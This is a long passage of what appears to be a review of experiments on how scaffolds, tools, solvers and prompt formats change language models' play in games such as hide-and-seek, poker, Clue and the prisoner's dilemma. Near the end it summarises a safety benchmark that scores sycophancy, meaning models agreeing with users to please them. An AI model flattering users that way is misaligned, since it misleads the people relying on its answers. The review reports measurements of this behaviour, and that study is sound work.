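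GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimates and in 52 (96.3%) with the true beliefs. The average squared error of its predictions fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

The researchers also supplied beliefs taken from other matches. GPT-5.4 did much worse with these than with the true ones, so the benefit came from the belief's content and not just from having a belief in the prompt. But using a true belief doesn't take much reasoning. If a hider expects the seeker to look left, it will probably hide on the right, and a seeker that knows this one rule can choose well.

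Working out the opponent's beliefs was harder. In a larger test of 24 recorded matches and 216 decisions, GPT-5.4 saw only the past moves and results. Asking it to state the opponent's belief as well as predict the opponent's next move lowered the average squared error of its predictions from 0.064 to 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance. Its belief estimates had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%.

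The past moves contained useful information. A separate predictor that the researchers had trained on other matches reached an error of 0.019 from the same observations. GPT-5.4 could also do the arithmetic. When the prompt gave it the program's rules, it calculated the opponent's next move almost exactly in 52 of 54 cases. Its main obstacle was that it didn't know those rules and lacked a good way to infer them from at most nine earlier rounds.

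Xie and colleagues also tried letting GPT-5.4 keep its earlier answers as memory and asking it for deeper estimates, such as what the opponent thinks the agent believes. The results were mixed, and this test used only six matches, one for each combination of role and opponent level.

The test with supplied beliefs was equally small, with 54 decisions from only six matches. GPT-5.4's choices had no effect on the recorded opponent. In a live match, the opponent would learn from those choices, so these results can't be converted into points won.

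Training can raise a model's scores without making its predictions accurate. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on completed forms, which changed its weights, and the model's score against the level 2 opponent rose in both roles. But on six recorded matches, the trained model's predictions had an average squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always answering 50%.

### Reconstructing a strategy by experiment

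An agent can learn about an opponent by watching past rounds, or by making unusual moves to see how the opponent reacts. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach with 75 programs that play five computer games, including poker and a game with competing snakes.

A language model had to write a program that makes the same moves as a hidden one. In each of five rounds, it saw the hidden program play 20 opponents and could also write up to five opponents of its own to test it. The researchers then compared the two programs' moves in new matches and measured how much of the gap between a simple starter program and the hidden one the model had closed. GPT-5 closed 72% of the gap, and the weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, closed 34%.

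Experiments lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means identical moves, but made almost no difference on average for two smaller models. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive a long time and show how the hidden program behaved in many situations. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote an opponent that did nothing.

Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether a reconstruction helps an agent win. Five models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs. They had either no information about the opponent's strategy, a reconstructed program or the original code. All five won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and most often with the original. Models that did poorly without help gained the most. As with GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek, an agent with the original code only had to respond to it, so the gap in win rates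 between the reconstruction and the original reflects mistakes in working out the opponent's strategy.

The scaffold affected the reconstructions too. Clearing the conversation after each round lowered recovery by 1 to 5 percentage points in four models. Moving GPT-5.5 from a minimal scaffold to OpenAI's Codex tool lowered its average distance from 0.15 to 0.12, and raising the reasoning setting lowered it to 0.08.

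Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that these hidden programs did not adapt to the agent or try to conceal their strategy, and that different programs can make the same moves in every situation the agent has seen. An accurate copy of the opponent can therefore be enough to win without showing why the opponent acts as it does.

### What a module reveals about the model

If a module supplies the opponent's beliefs or strategy, its success shows that the model can use this information when it is in the prompt, but not that the model could have found it. GPT-5.4's 96.3% is evidence only of the ability to use the information.

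A module that only asks the model a question adds no information about the opponent. If the model answers correctly and acts on the answer, as GPT-4 did when it began to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes, it could evidently work out the opponent's pattern but needed a prompt to use it. Researchers still have to check the answer, because a higher payoff doesn't show that it was correct. Gemini's payoff rose even though its predictions were worse than chance.

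Other modules carry out part of the agent's task outside the model. In Cross and colleagues' system, the scaffold kept score of the model's hypotheses, and the model might not track an opponent as well without that scorekeeping.

Poor play without a module is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since people's performance depends on how a task is framed too. In Devaine and colleagues' experiment, participants beat the programs that reasoned about them when they believed they were playing hide-and-seek against other people, but lost to the same programs when they believed they were choosing between slot machines. The choices and feedback were the same in both cases.

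## Calculators, solvers and prescribed procedures

In the hide-and-seek experiment, GPT-5.4 chose well once the prompt contained the opponent's true belief, because the hardest part of the work was already done. Calculators, records, written procedures and solvers also do part of a player's work, but by exact rules, unlike the second language model that imitated the opponent in simulated negotiations. They differ in how much of the decision they take over:

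| Aid | What it takes over | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | Decide what to calculate and how to use the answer |
| Record of what is known | Remembering clues and combining them | Look for new clues and decide when to act |
| Prescribed procedure | The choice and order of the reasoning steps | Carry out each step |
| Solver | The choice of the move | Describe the position correctly and pass on the move |

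The more an aid takes over, the less we can learn about the model from a good result.

### A game that rewards unpredictability

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested language models on a version of matching pennies. In one variant, the players earn these amounts in dollars, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
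| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. Whichever moves they choose, one player would have done better by switching, so no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. The game has only a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other player the same expected payoff from either move.

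Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then expects 10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right, and these are equal when p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 80q + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/8.

Row's prize of 80 doesn't appear in the equation for p. Raising the prize makes Column play Left less often, but Row should still play Top exactly half the time.

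### A slip that looks like a preference

Suppose a model plays Row and expects Column to choose Left 10% of the time. Top is worth 8 + 9 = 17 on average and Bottom is worth 1 + 18 = 19, so the model should choose Bottom. If it mistakenly adds 8 and 9 to get 27, it will choose Top instead. Someone who sees only its moves might conclude that the model likes to gamble, because a player who enjoys a small chance of a large prize would also choose Top.

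A calculator can separate these explanations. The scaffold calculates the average payoffs, 17 and 19, and puts them in the prompt. If the model switches to Bottom, an arithmetic slip probably caused its earlier choice. If it stays with Top, the arithmetic wasn't the problem, and the model may prefer the gamble or may have ignored the figures. Asking it which move earns more on average would help distinguish these two possibilities.

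Something similar happened in the dictator game, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other has to accept. Economists usually take the choice as evidence of the first player's preferences. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) told three early OpenAI models to put the other player's income first. GPT-3 did so in only 1 of 30 choices. In one example that the researchers examined closely, GPT-3 mixed up the numbers, while GPT-3.5 wrongly treated the option with the higher total as the one that gave the other player the most. Both mistakes look like a lack of altruism, but a calculator would probably have corrected only GPT-3's.

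### Correct arithmetic with the wrong strategy

Foster's six models included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each decision was a single round in a new conversation. When the models reasoned in writing and played Row with the payoffs above, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers, although the equilibrium rate is 50%. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same kind of game, people chose Top 96% of the time.

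A calculator wouldn't necessarily change this. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Top is worth 45 on average and Bottom only 15, so Top is the right choice under that assumption. Row's mistake is overlooking that Column can also see the prize of 80 and has a reason to avoid Left.

Foster also lowered the 80 to 20, which makes the two moves equally attractive against an unpredictable opponent. The models then chose Top about half the time overall, as in the equilibrium, but only because Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts. Gemma 4 picked whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its answers as Row, and the other five models nearly always did the same.

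A model that knows the right probabilities for a mixed strategy must still choose at random according to them. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, such as 1/4. None of them could do this reliably without help, even when they could see their previous choices. Foster then let them request random numbers between 0 and 1, so a model could follow a probability of 1/4 by choosing the first letter whenever the number was below 0.25. This tool made the choices match the stated probabilities much more closely. It doesn't help a model find the right probabilities, though, and most models remained exploitable in the game.

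Foster's experiment isolates the tool's effect unusually well because the model's weights stay fixed and the tool does only one thing. Few published tests seem to give a fixed model only a calculator or a code interpreter in bargaining, auctions or matrix games. *STRIDE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests a model with tools in bargaining games, but gives it much more than a calculator.

In STRIDE, the model chooses from ready-made operations, such as calculating its payoff from a deal or updating its beliefs about the other player, and a separate memory stores the results. Worked examples show it which operations to use and in what order. The model first lists the operations it needs, then fills in the inputs for each one in a separate call, because it made more mistakes when it did both at once. Li and colleagues report high success rates, but the operations, the memory and the examples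 all contribute to them.

### A table of remaining possibilities

In the board game Clue, players work out which suspect, weapon and room are on three hidden cards. Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026), in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, had six agents play a text version, three running on GPT-4o mini and three on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent held three of the other 18 cards. On its turn, an agent suggests a combination, and another agent that holds any of those cards has to show one privately to the agent that made the suggestion. The others see that someone showed a card, but not which card.

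The researchers wrote a program that keeps a table for each player, marking every card as yes, no or maybe for every place it could be. If a player can't disprove a suggestion, the program marks all three suggested cards as no for that player. If a player shows another agent a card, the program records that the player holds at least one of the three. Before each turn, the scaffold adds the current table to the prompt. Once only one combination is possible, the table also includes the solution.

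Each version of the experiment consisted of six games:

| Version | Solution cards named correctly, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| No player has the table | 0.81 |
| All six players have the table | 2.94 |
| Two of the six have it: players with the table | 2.67 |
| Two of the six have it: players without the table | 2.71 |

Without the table, no player named all three cards. Yet by about round 18 of 20, the players had on average seen almost every card that wasn't part of the solution. Listing the cards they hadn't seen would have given them the answer, so their main problem was keeping track of the information they had. When everyone had the table, 34 of the 36 players found the solution.

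In the mixed games, players without the table did as well as those with it. Ansell and Toney-Wails propose that the players with the table made more informative suggestions, which helped everyone. About a fifth of the deductions by players without the table were wrong in the mixed games, about the same as when nobody had it, so they probably had better evidence but didn't reason any better. A player can also benefit without much reasoning, because everyone sees when nobody can disprove a suggestion, and that combination is then likely to be the solution.

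This spillover can distort comparisons between players with and without an aid in the same game. In these mixed games, such a comparison would make the table look useless. Measuring how much the table helps requires games in which nobody has it.

The players also didn't always act on the information in the table. When all of them had it, the table had identified the solution for 33 of the 36 players before the game ended. The accusation that ended the game came an average of 11.1 turns after that for GPT-4o mini players and 8.2 turns after for Gemini players. A round has six turns, so many of them had at least one chance to accuse but kept looking for clues. The table lets the researchers rule out uncertainty about the cards as a good reason for waiting. The delay could still reflect caution or a failure to use the information in the prompt.

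Six games per version is a small sample, and both models are small and fairly old. The table also combines a shorter prompt, a better memory and correct logic, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped most.

### Prescribed steps for matrix games

A written procedure leaves the calculation to the model but tells it what to calculate. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, wrote such procedures for models that are now old. For games in which both players move at once, the model has to:

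1. Take each of its own moves in turn, find the opponent's best reply and note its own payoff.
2. Take each of the opponent's moves in turn and find its own best reply.
3. Combine the results and look for a pair of moves that are best replies to each other.

In games where players take turns, the model works backwards from the final move. It finds the best choice for that move, assumes the player will make it, and then does the same for the move before it.

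The researchers tested five games of each kind, ten times each. The table shows how often both players reached an equilibrium, averaged over the ten games. The models already reasoned step by step without the procedure.

| Model | Without procedure | With procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 71% |
| o1 | 78% | 81% |

These averages come from the results for the individual games. The paper's printed averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are slightly lower.

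The procedure helped most in the longer turn-taking games. In one with three stages, GPT-4o went from 0 to 9 successes out of 10. It helped much less when a game had two equilibria that favoured different players. In one such game, where two drivers meet at a crossing and one should go while the other waits, Claude 3 Opus reached an equilibrium in 7 of 10 games without the procedure and 1 of 10 with it. The steps identify both equilibria but not which driver should go, and two copies of a model that follow the same steps may well make the same choice. The procedure would also fail in Foster's game, where no pair of fixed moves passes the third step, whereas all ten of Hua and colleagues' games have an equilibrium without randomness.

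The escalation game again shows how hard it can be to tell a calculation error from a preference. Alice can stop at once, which gives both players 0. If she continues, Bob will do better by fighting back than by giving in, and she will end up with −1, so she should stop. Claude 3 Opus advised her to continue because a possible 1 or −1 was better than a certain 0. Hua and colleagues attribute this partly to a reluctance to accept 0 and partly to errors in calculation. A program that worked out Bob's choice and put "continue: −1, stop: 0" in the prompt could have tested these explanations.

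More equilibrium play can also mean less cooperation. When the players could exchange messages before a single-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and the two Claude models usually agreed to cooperate and kept the agreement. Both players defected in at most 1 of 10 games without the procedure, and in 9 or 10 of 10 with it. This is a large improvement by Hua and colleagues' measure, although each player earned 1 point when both defected, instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating.

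### A procedure for private values

For bargaining, Hua and colleagues used a task in which Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls. All the items together are worth 10 points to each player, but each knows only their own values. The procedure aims for an *envy-free* division, in which neither player would rather have the other's share:

1. Begin by treating every possible set of values for the other player as equally likely.
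2. Among the divisions that might be envy-free, propose the one that is worth the most to yourself.
3. If the other player refuses, give less weight to the values under which they should have accepted.
4. Repeat until both agree.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, but the version they ran treats all sets of values that could explain a refusal alike, so it mostly just eliminates the sets that couldn't. By the end of a negotiation, the procedure had eliminated about 70% of the possible sets.

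Hua and colleagues chose cases in which the two players wanted similar things. The results cover 44 negotiations for each model, and the best possible total was 12.48 points.

| Model | Agreements | Envy-free | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% → 100% | 70% → 98% | 11.11 → 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 64% → 100% | 39% → 100% | 7.14 → 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% → 100% | 27% → 93% | 5.70 → 12.31 |

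Claude 3 Opus had the lowest total without the procedure and the highest with it, although the three totals with the procedure are very close. The fairer results don't show that the models care about fairness, because the procedure required them to look for envy-free divisions. A prescribed procedure can therefore change what a player aims for as well as how it plays.

### When only one side follows the procedure

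This goal can be costly if the other player doesn't share it. The table gives average points for Alice and then Bob:

| Model | Both follow it | Only Alice | Only Bob | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.93, 6.16 | 4.88, 6.57 | 6.39, 5.70 | 5.55, 5.57 |
| GPT-4o | 5.93, 6.25 | 3.66, 6.18 | 5.75, 4.14 | 2.80, 4.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.82, 6.50 | 5.09, 5.53 | 4.86, 4.57 | 2.68, 3.02 |

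Whenever only one player followed the procedure, the other player earned more. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the concern for fairness, which leads the player following the procedure to make more generous offers.

A player who earns less than the other can still be better off following the procedure. With Claude 3 Opus, both Alice and Bob always earned more by following it, whether or not the other did, because they reached many more agreements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already reached agreement 95% of the time without help, so it had less to gain. As Alice, it did better without the procedure, whether or not Bob followed it.

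Hua and colleagues describe Sonnet's situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with following the procedure as the cooperative choice. Whether that is right depends on Bob's score when only he follows the procedure. The paper gives this score as 5.70 in one place and 5.07 in another, but only 5.70 fits the printed total of 12.09. With 5.70, Bob scores 0.13 points higher by following the procedure when Alice doesn't, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. However, 44 negotiations are too few to establish that such a small difference is real.

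### A poker solver

A poker solver can choose the model's moves for it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first tested eight models without help in two simplified forms of poker. In the smaller game, Leduc Hold'em, all eight lost chips to CFR+, a program that approximates equilibrium play by repeatedly shifting towards moves that would have done better. Some of the larger models beat programs trained by other methods.

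The researchers found three kinds of mistake in the models' written reasoning: rules of thumb in place of calculation, factual errors about the cards, and moves that contradicted the reasoning. GPT-4o made the last two in a single hand. It judged a king and a ten too weak to continue profitably, although an odds calculator gives this hand about a 60% chance of winning. It finally concluded that it should call, but then folded. A calculator would have shown that the hand was strong, but it would not have stopped the model from contradicting its own conclusion.

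The team's main system, ToolPoker, is based on Qwen2.5-7B. It sends a description of the position to a solver, which returns a recommended move, the chance of winning and the hands the opponent might hold. The researchers changed the model's weights by training it to use this information. They first trained it to imitate examples, then rewarded it for choosing the solver's move, using the right format and calling the tool correctly.

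The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games of Leduc Hold'em. NFSP and DMC are programs that learned by playing against themselves.

| Player | Weights | NFSP | DMC | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no solver | Original | −57.5 | −73.0 | −68.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no solver | Original | +41.5 | −22.0 | −24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a solver's help but playing without it | Changed | −37.0 | −43.5 | −34.0 |
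| ToolPoker | Changed | +11.5 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| ToolPoker, trained without the reward for the solver's move | Changed | −58.5 | −72.0 | −54.5 |

Only the first two rows use the original weights, and neither player has a solver. No reported comparison includes an untrained model with the solver, so the improvement from −68.5 to −3.0 against CFR+ combines the effects of the solver and the training.

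The last row suggests that the solver alone may not be enough. That version had also learned to call the solver, but the researchers never rewarded it for making the recommended move, and it played about as badly as the original model. Dai and colleagues note that its moves matched the solver's output less closely. A stronger model might follow the advice without being trained to, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

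### When the model only passes on the move

If the model describes every position correctly and always makes the move the solver recommends, its own ability to play has no effect on the result, and the strategy is the solver's. A developer could replace the model with another that does the same, or with a few lines of ordinary code, and the results would differ only by luck.

A comparison with unaided play would still show large differences between models. Against CFR+ in Leduc Hold'em, Qwen2.5-3B lost 114 chips without help and GPT-4o lost 8. If both models played the moves given by a solver equivalent to CFR+, they would break even on average. The solver would then appear to help Qwen2.5-3B about 14 times as much, but only because Qwen2.5-3B played worse without it.

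In ToolPoker, Dai and colleagues observed two ways that real systems can fall short of this limit. The model sometimes described the cards incorrectly, so the solver analysed the wrong situation, and sometimes received the right move from the solver but made another. A solver that returns probabilities instead of one move adds a third difficulty, because the model then has to choose a move at random according to those probabilities.

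Playing the equilibrium move a solver gives also isn't always best. If Column always plays Left in Foster's game, a Row player who follows the equilibrium earns 45 on average, while one who notices the pattern and always plays Top earns 80. Something similar may have happened in poker. GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 chips from NFSP without help, while ToolPoker won only 11.5, although luck could account for part of that gap over 100 games.

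A model can score well whether it checks the solver's advice or merely copies it. To find out which it does, researchers could have the solver occasionally recommend an obviously bad move, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and see whether the model follows it.

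## How much the scaffold changes compared with the model

When a solver chooses every move and the model only passes it on, the differences between models disappear. Other scaffolds preserve, widen or reverse those differences. Whether the scaffold or the model matters more therefore depends on which scaffolds, models and games an experiment compares.

### Main effects and interactions

When an experiment runs every model under every scaffold, a scaffold's *main effect* is the average change it causes across the models. A model's main effect is its average difference from the other models across the scaffolds. With two models and two scaffolds, the interaction effect, which can't be calculated from the main effects, is the first model's change between scaffolds minus the second's.

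As an example, the table gives the cooperation rates, in percent, of two models playing the traveler's dilemma in Liu and colleagues' tests of history length.

| | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.8 | 12.6 | −80.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70.3 | 35.3 | −35.0 |
| Difference | +22.5 | −22.7 | −45.2 |

The main effect of the longer history, averaged over the two models, is a fall of 57.6 points in cooperation. Averaged over both history lengths, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 52.7% of the time and Gemma 52.8%, so the main effect of the model is 0.1 points. The models differ by more than 22 points at each history length, but in opposite directions, so the differences nearly cancel in the average. The interaction is 45.2 points.

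A large interaction between model and scaffold can leave the models' ranking unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same scaffold change lowered GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation by 71.5 points and left Gemma's at 100%. The interaction is therefore 71.5 points, but Gemma was more cooperative at both lengths.

Each rate in the table averages only three runs. With 2 visible rounds, the standard deviations were 7.7 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 6.8 for Gemma; with 80, they were 15.4 for both. This gives the interaction a standard error of about 15 points, so the two models probably respond differently, but by an uncertain amount. The reversal is less certain, because runs that vary this much could produce a 22.7-point gap at 80 rounds by chance. At 20 and 40 rounds, both models had standard deviations above 40 points, so a ranking there would mean very little. These two models are also only one of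 21 possible pairs in this game, and some of those pairs would probably switch places by chance.

Main effects also depend on which scaffolds are averaged. With 10 visible rounds instead of two, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time and Gemma 51.2%. Averaging over 10 and 80 rounds would make GPT-OSS-120B look 13 points more cooperative than Gemma.

### Shares of the variation in four games

The same approach works for all seven models. Start with each model's cooperation rate at two history lengths and measure how widely the fourteen rates spread around their overall mean. Part of this variance comes from differences between the models' averages and part from the difference between the averages at the two lengths. The rest is interaction. Applied to Liu and colleagues' published rates, the calculation gives these shares:

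| Game and history lengths | Model | History length | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 and 80 | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| Public goods, 2 and 80 | 67% | 19% | 13% |
| Traveler's dilemma, 2 and 80 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Trust game, 2 and 80 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 0 and 1 | 11% | 77% | 11% |

Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, the choice of model accounts for more than half of the variation in every game. Between 0 and 1 visible round in the prisoner's dilemma, it accounts for only about a ninth, because every model cooperates almost fully once it can see a single round. Whether the model or the scaffold matters more can therefore depend on the number of rounds compared, even with the same game and the same weights. The interaction shares are probably somewhat too high, since they also include chance differences between runs.

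### One persona in three formats

A longer history gives the model more information. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, studied changes that are meant to leave the information the same. They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and tested models from four families: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Two copies of a model with the same prompt played each other, 30 times in each condition. The researchers changed one of three parts of the prompt at a time:

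- **Persona format.** The persona tells the player to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. It appeared as prose, as a bulleted list or as a two-column table.
- **Game wording.** The rules used standard terms, spoke of cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, or described the choice in terms of risk.
- **Presentation of memory.** The prompt showed all past rounds as a table or in full sentences, with or without summary statistics.

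The table gives changes in cooperation in percentage points. The last two rows show the largest difference between any two versions, whatever its direction.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game wording | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
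| Presentation of memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions when its persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written as a list, a fall of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). Presenting its memory differently changed its cooperation rate by at most 6.2 points. Gemini's rate changed by up to 13.8 points, but its games varied so much that this could be chance. These results don't conflict with the large effects of history length, because Ye and colleagues changed the layout of the record, not the number of rounds in it.

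The prose, list and table versions of the persona differ in wording. The prose mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list gives it a line of its own. But the table uses almost the same phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table, so the phrases alone can't explain why its cooperation collapsed with the list. They might explain why Gemini cooperated less, since the list and the table lowered its cooperation equally.

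Two details make the sizes of these effects less certain. If the software twice failed to find a valid move in an answer, it recorded a defection, so a format that produced more malformed answers would look less cooperative. The experiments also seem to have had different baseline cooperation rates. The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate with the standard wording can't have been above 80.7%. Yet that test used the same prose persona that gave 98.2% in the persona test, so some other part of the prompt probably differed.

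In an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari, changing a game's cover story reversed the ranking of three models by how often they cooperated. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) estimated the rates from that experiment's charts in *Same Game, Different Story*. When a single-round prisoner's dilemma was presented as a business meeting, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 8.7% of games, LLaMa-2 in 3.3% and GPT-4 in none. When it was presented as a conversation between friends, the rates were 32.3%, 91.3% and 98.7%.

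GPT-3.5's play changed least with the prompt in that game, but not because it understood the incentives better. In another game, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time in the business story and 43% in the friendly one, while GPT-4 cooperated every time in both.

### When both players get the new prompt

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four scripted opponents: tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. They took the size of the change in cooperation against each opponent, ignoring its direction, and averaged the four. They then compared this average, S_fixed, with the change between two copies of the model, S_LLM:

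A = S_LLM − S_fixed

If A is positive, play between copies amplifies the effect of the prompt, and if A is negative, it weakens it.

An invented example shows how amplification can arise. A player uses permanent retaliation, and a new persona changes only its first move, giving it a 30% chance of defecting in round 1. Over ten rounds, this lowers its cooperation by 3 points against each of the three scripted players that never respond to it. Tit-for-tat answers the opening defection with its own, which triggers permanent retaliation, and cooperation falls by 27 points. When two copies of the player meet, either can defect first, and cooperation falls by 47 points. S_fixed is then 9 points, S_LLM is 47, and A is 38.

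The payoffs in Ye and colleagues' games suggest a similar process. If c is the cooperation rate and x is the share of rounds in which only one player cooperates, each player earns an average of 1 + 2c + 0.5x points a round. When GPT-5.2's persona changed from prose to a list, its average payoff fell by 1.478 points. Given the fall in c, x rose by only about 5 percentage points. With the list, the two players must have made the same move in more than 90% of rounds, compared with only 65% if each had cooperated 23% of the time without reacting to the other. Both players defected in most rounds, and most of the remaining cooperation was mutual.

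The next table compares changes against the scripted opponents with changes between copies, in percentage points.

| Model | Prose or list: scripted | Prose or list: copies | Prose or table: scripted | Prose or table: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

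In three families, changing from prose to a list had a larger effect when copies played each other than when they played scripted opponents, but in DeepSeek the effect was smaller. One likely reason is that the DeepSeek players rarely provoked each other. Their payoff fell by 0.013 points a round, about as much as expected if each additional defection replaced mutual cooperation with one-sided defection and the other player didn't retaliate. Some scripted opponents defect whatever the model does, so a persona that changes the model's response to defection has far more opportunity to affect play against them.

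Having each model play a copy of itself weakened the effect of switching from prose to a table for GPT-5.2 and Claude, strengthened it for Gemini and made no detectable difference for DeepSeek. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would conclude that prose and a table are interchangeable, even though the choice between them changed its cooperation against scripted opponents by an average of 59 points.

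The measure can make amplification look stronger than it is, because three of the four scripted opponents never respond to the model and their results can pull the average down. A fairer measure would compare play between copies with play against tit-for-tat alone. In the invented example, that would reduce the gap from 38 points to 20.

A model's sensitivity to one part of a scaffold also doesn't predict its sensitivity to another. Ye and colleagues ran a second simulation, without payoffs, in which 100 agents with fixed opinions posted and replied on a social network. Rewriting the personas as prose instead of bullets had the largest effect on GPT-5.2, lowering a standard index of how much agents interact with others who share their opinion by 0.194. Doubling the memory from two rounds to four raised the same index by 0.06 to 0.09 for the other three models but made no clear difference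 for GPT-5.2.

### Small averages in safety tests

Two other experiments from 2026 compare scaffolds on a larger scale, but neither measures strategy. One scores the safety of answers and the other scores success at tasks, and in both the model works without another player who responds to its choices. Their effect sizes therefore can't be carried over to games, where changing one move can change the rest of the game. The experiments also show that averages across models and tests can mislead, and this does apply to games.

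Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct.** The model reasons in steps and can call simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers.
- **Critic.** A second call to the same model criticises the first answer, and the model may revise it once.
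- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into parts, answers them in separate calls and combines the results.

The table shows how each scaffold changed the percentage of safe answers.

| Scaffold | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −2.8 to +2.4 |
| Critic | −0.8 | −3.9 to +3.8 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −15.5 to +0.9 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to no scaffold if its average effect was clearly within 2 percentage points of zero. ReAct and the critic met this criterion. In a separate calculation, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in the answers, the model 1.5% and the choice of test 15.1%.

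The scaffold can account for only 0.5% of the variance in answers and still lower the average safety rate by 7.3 points. The four average safety rates were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and their variance is about 0.0009. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the variance of the answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.19 gives just under 0.5%. Most of the variance is between answers that the same model gives to the same test under the same scaffold, and no change of scaffold would remove that.

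Large effects also look small on this scale in games. In the traveler's dilemma example, the 45.2-point interaction explains only about 5% of the variance in individual moves. The shares in the earlier table of four games are much higher because they describe differences between average rates and leave out the variation between single moves, so the two kinds of percentage can't be compared.

### How opposite changes cancel

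On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8, a difference of 35.6. The average change across the models was 0.4 points, so a developer who read only the average would miss the large effect on both of these models.

Changes can also cancel out between questions. Averaged over all four tests, Llama 4's score under map-reduce rose by only 0.9 points, because declines on other questions offset most of its improvement on sycophancy. The critic had passed the equivalence test, but it also had opposite effects on different questions within the bias test. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose accompanying text contained the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose text didn't. The critic seems to have made the models more willing to answer that they couldn't tell, whether or not the text contained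 the answer.

Averaging the sizes of the changes without their signs, as Ye and colleagues did for the scripted opponents, keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. But it also counts random variation as sensitivity, so a scaffold with no effect would still score above zero. Reporting each model's signed change with its margin of error avoids both problems.

Some of the decline under map-reduce happened because the model split multiple-choice questions into separate calls that usually didn't include the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none.

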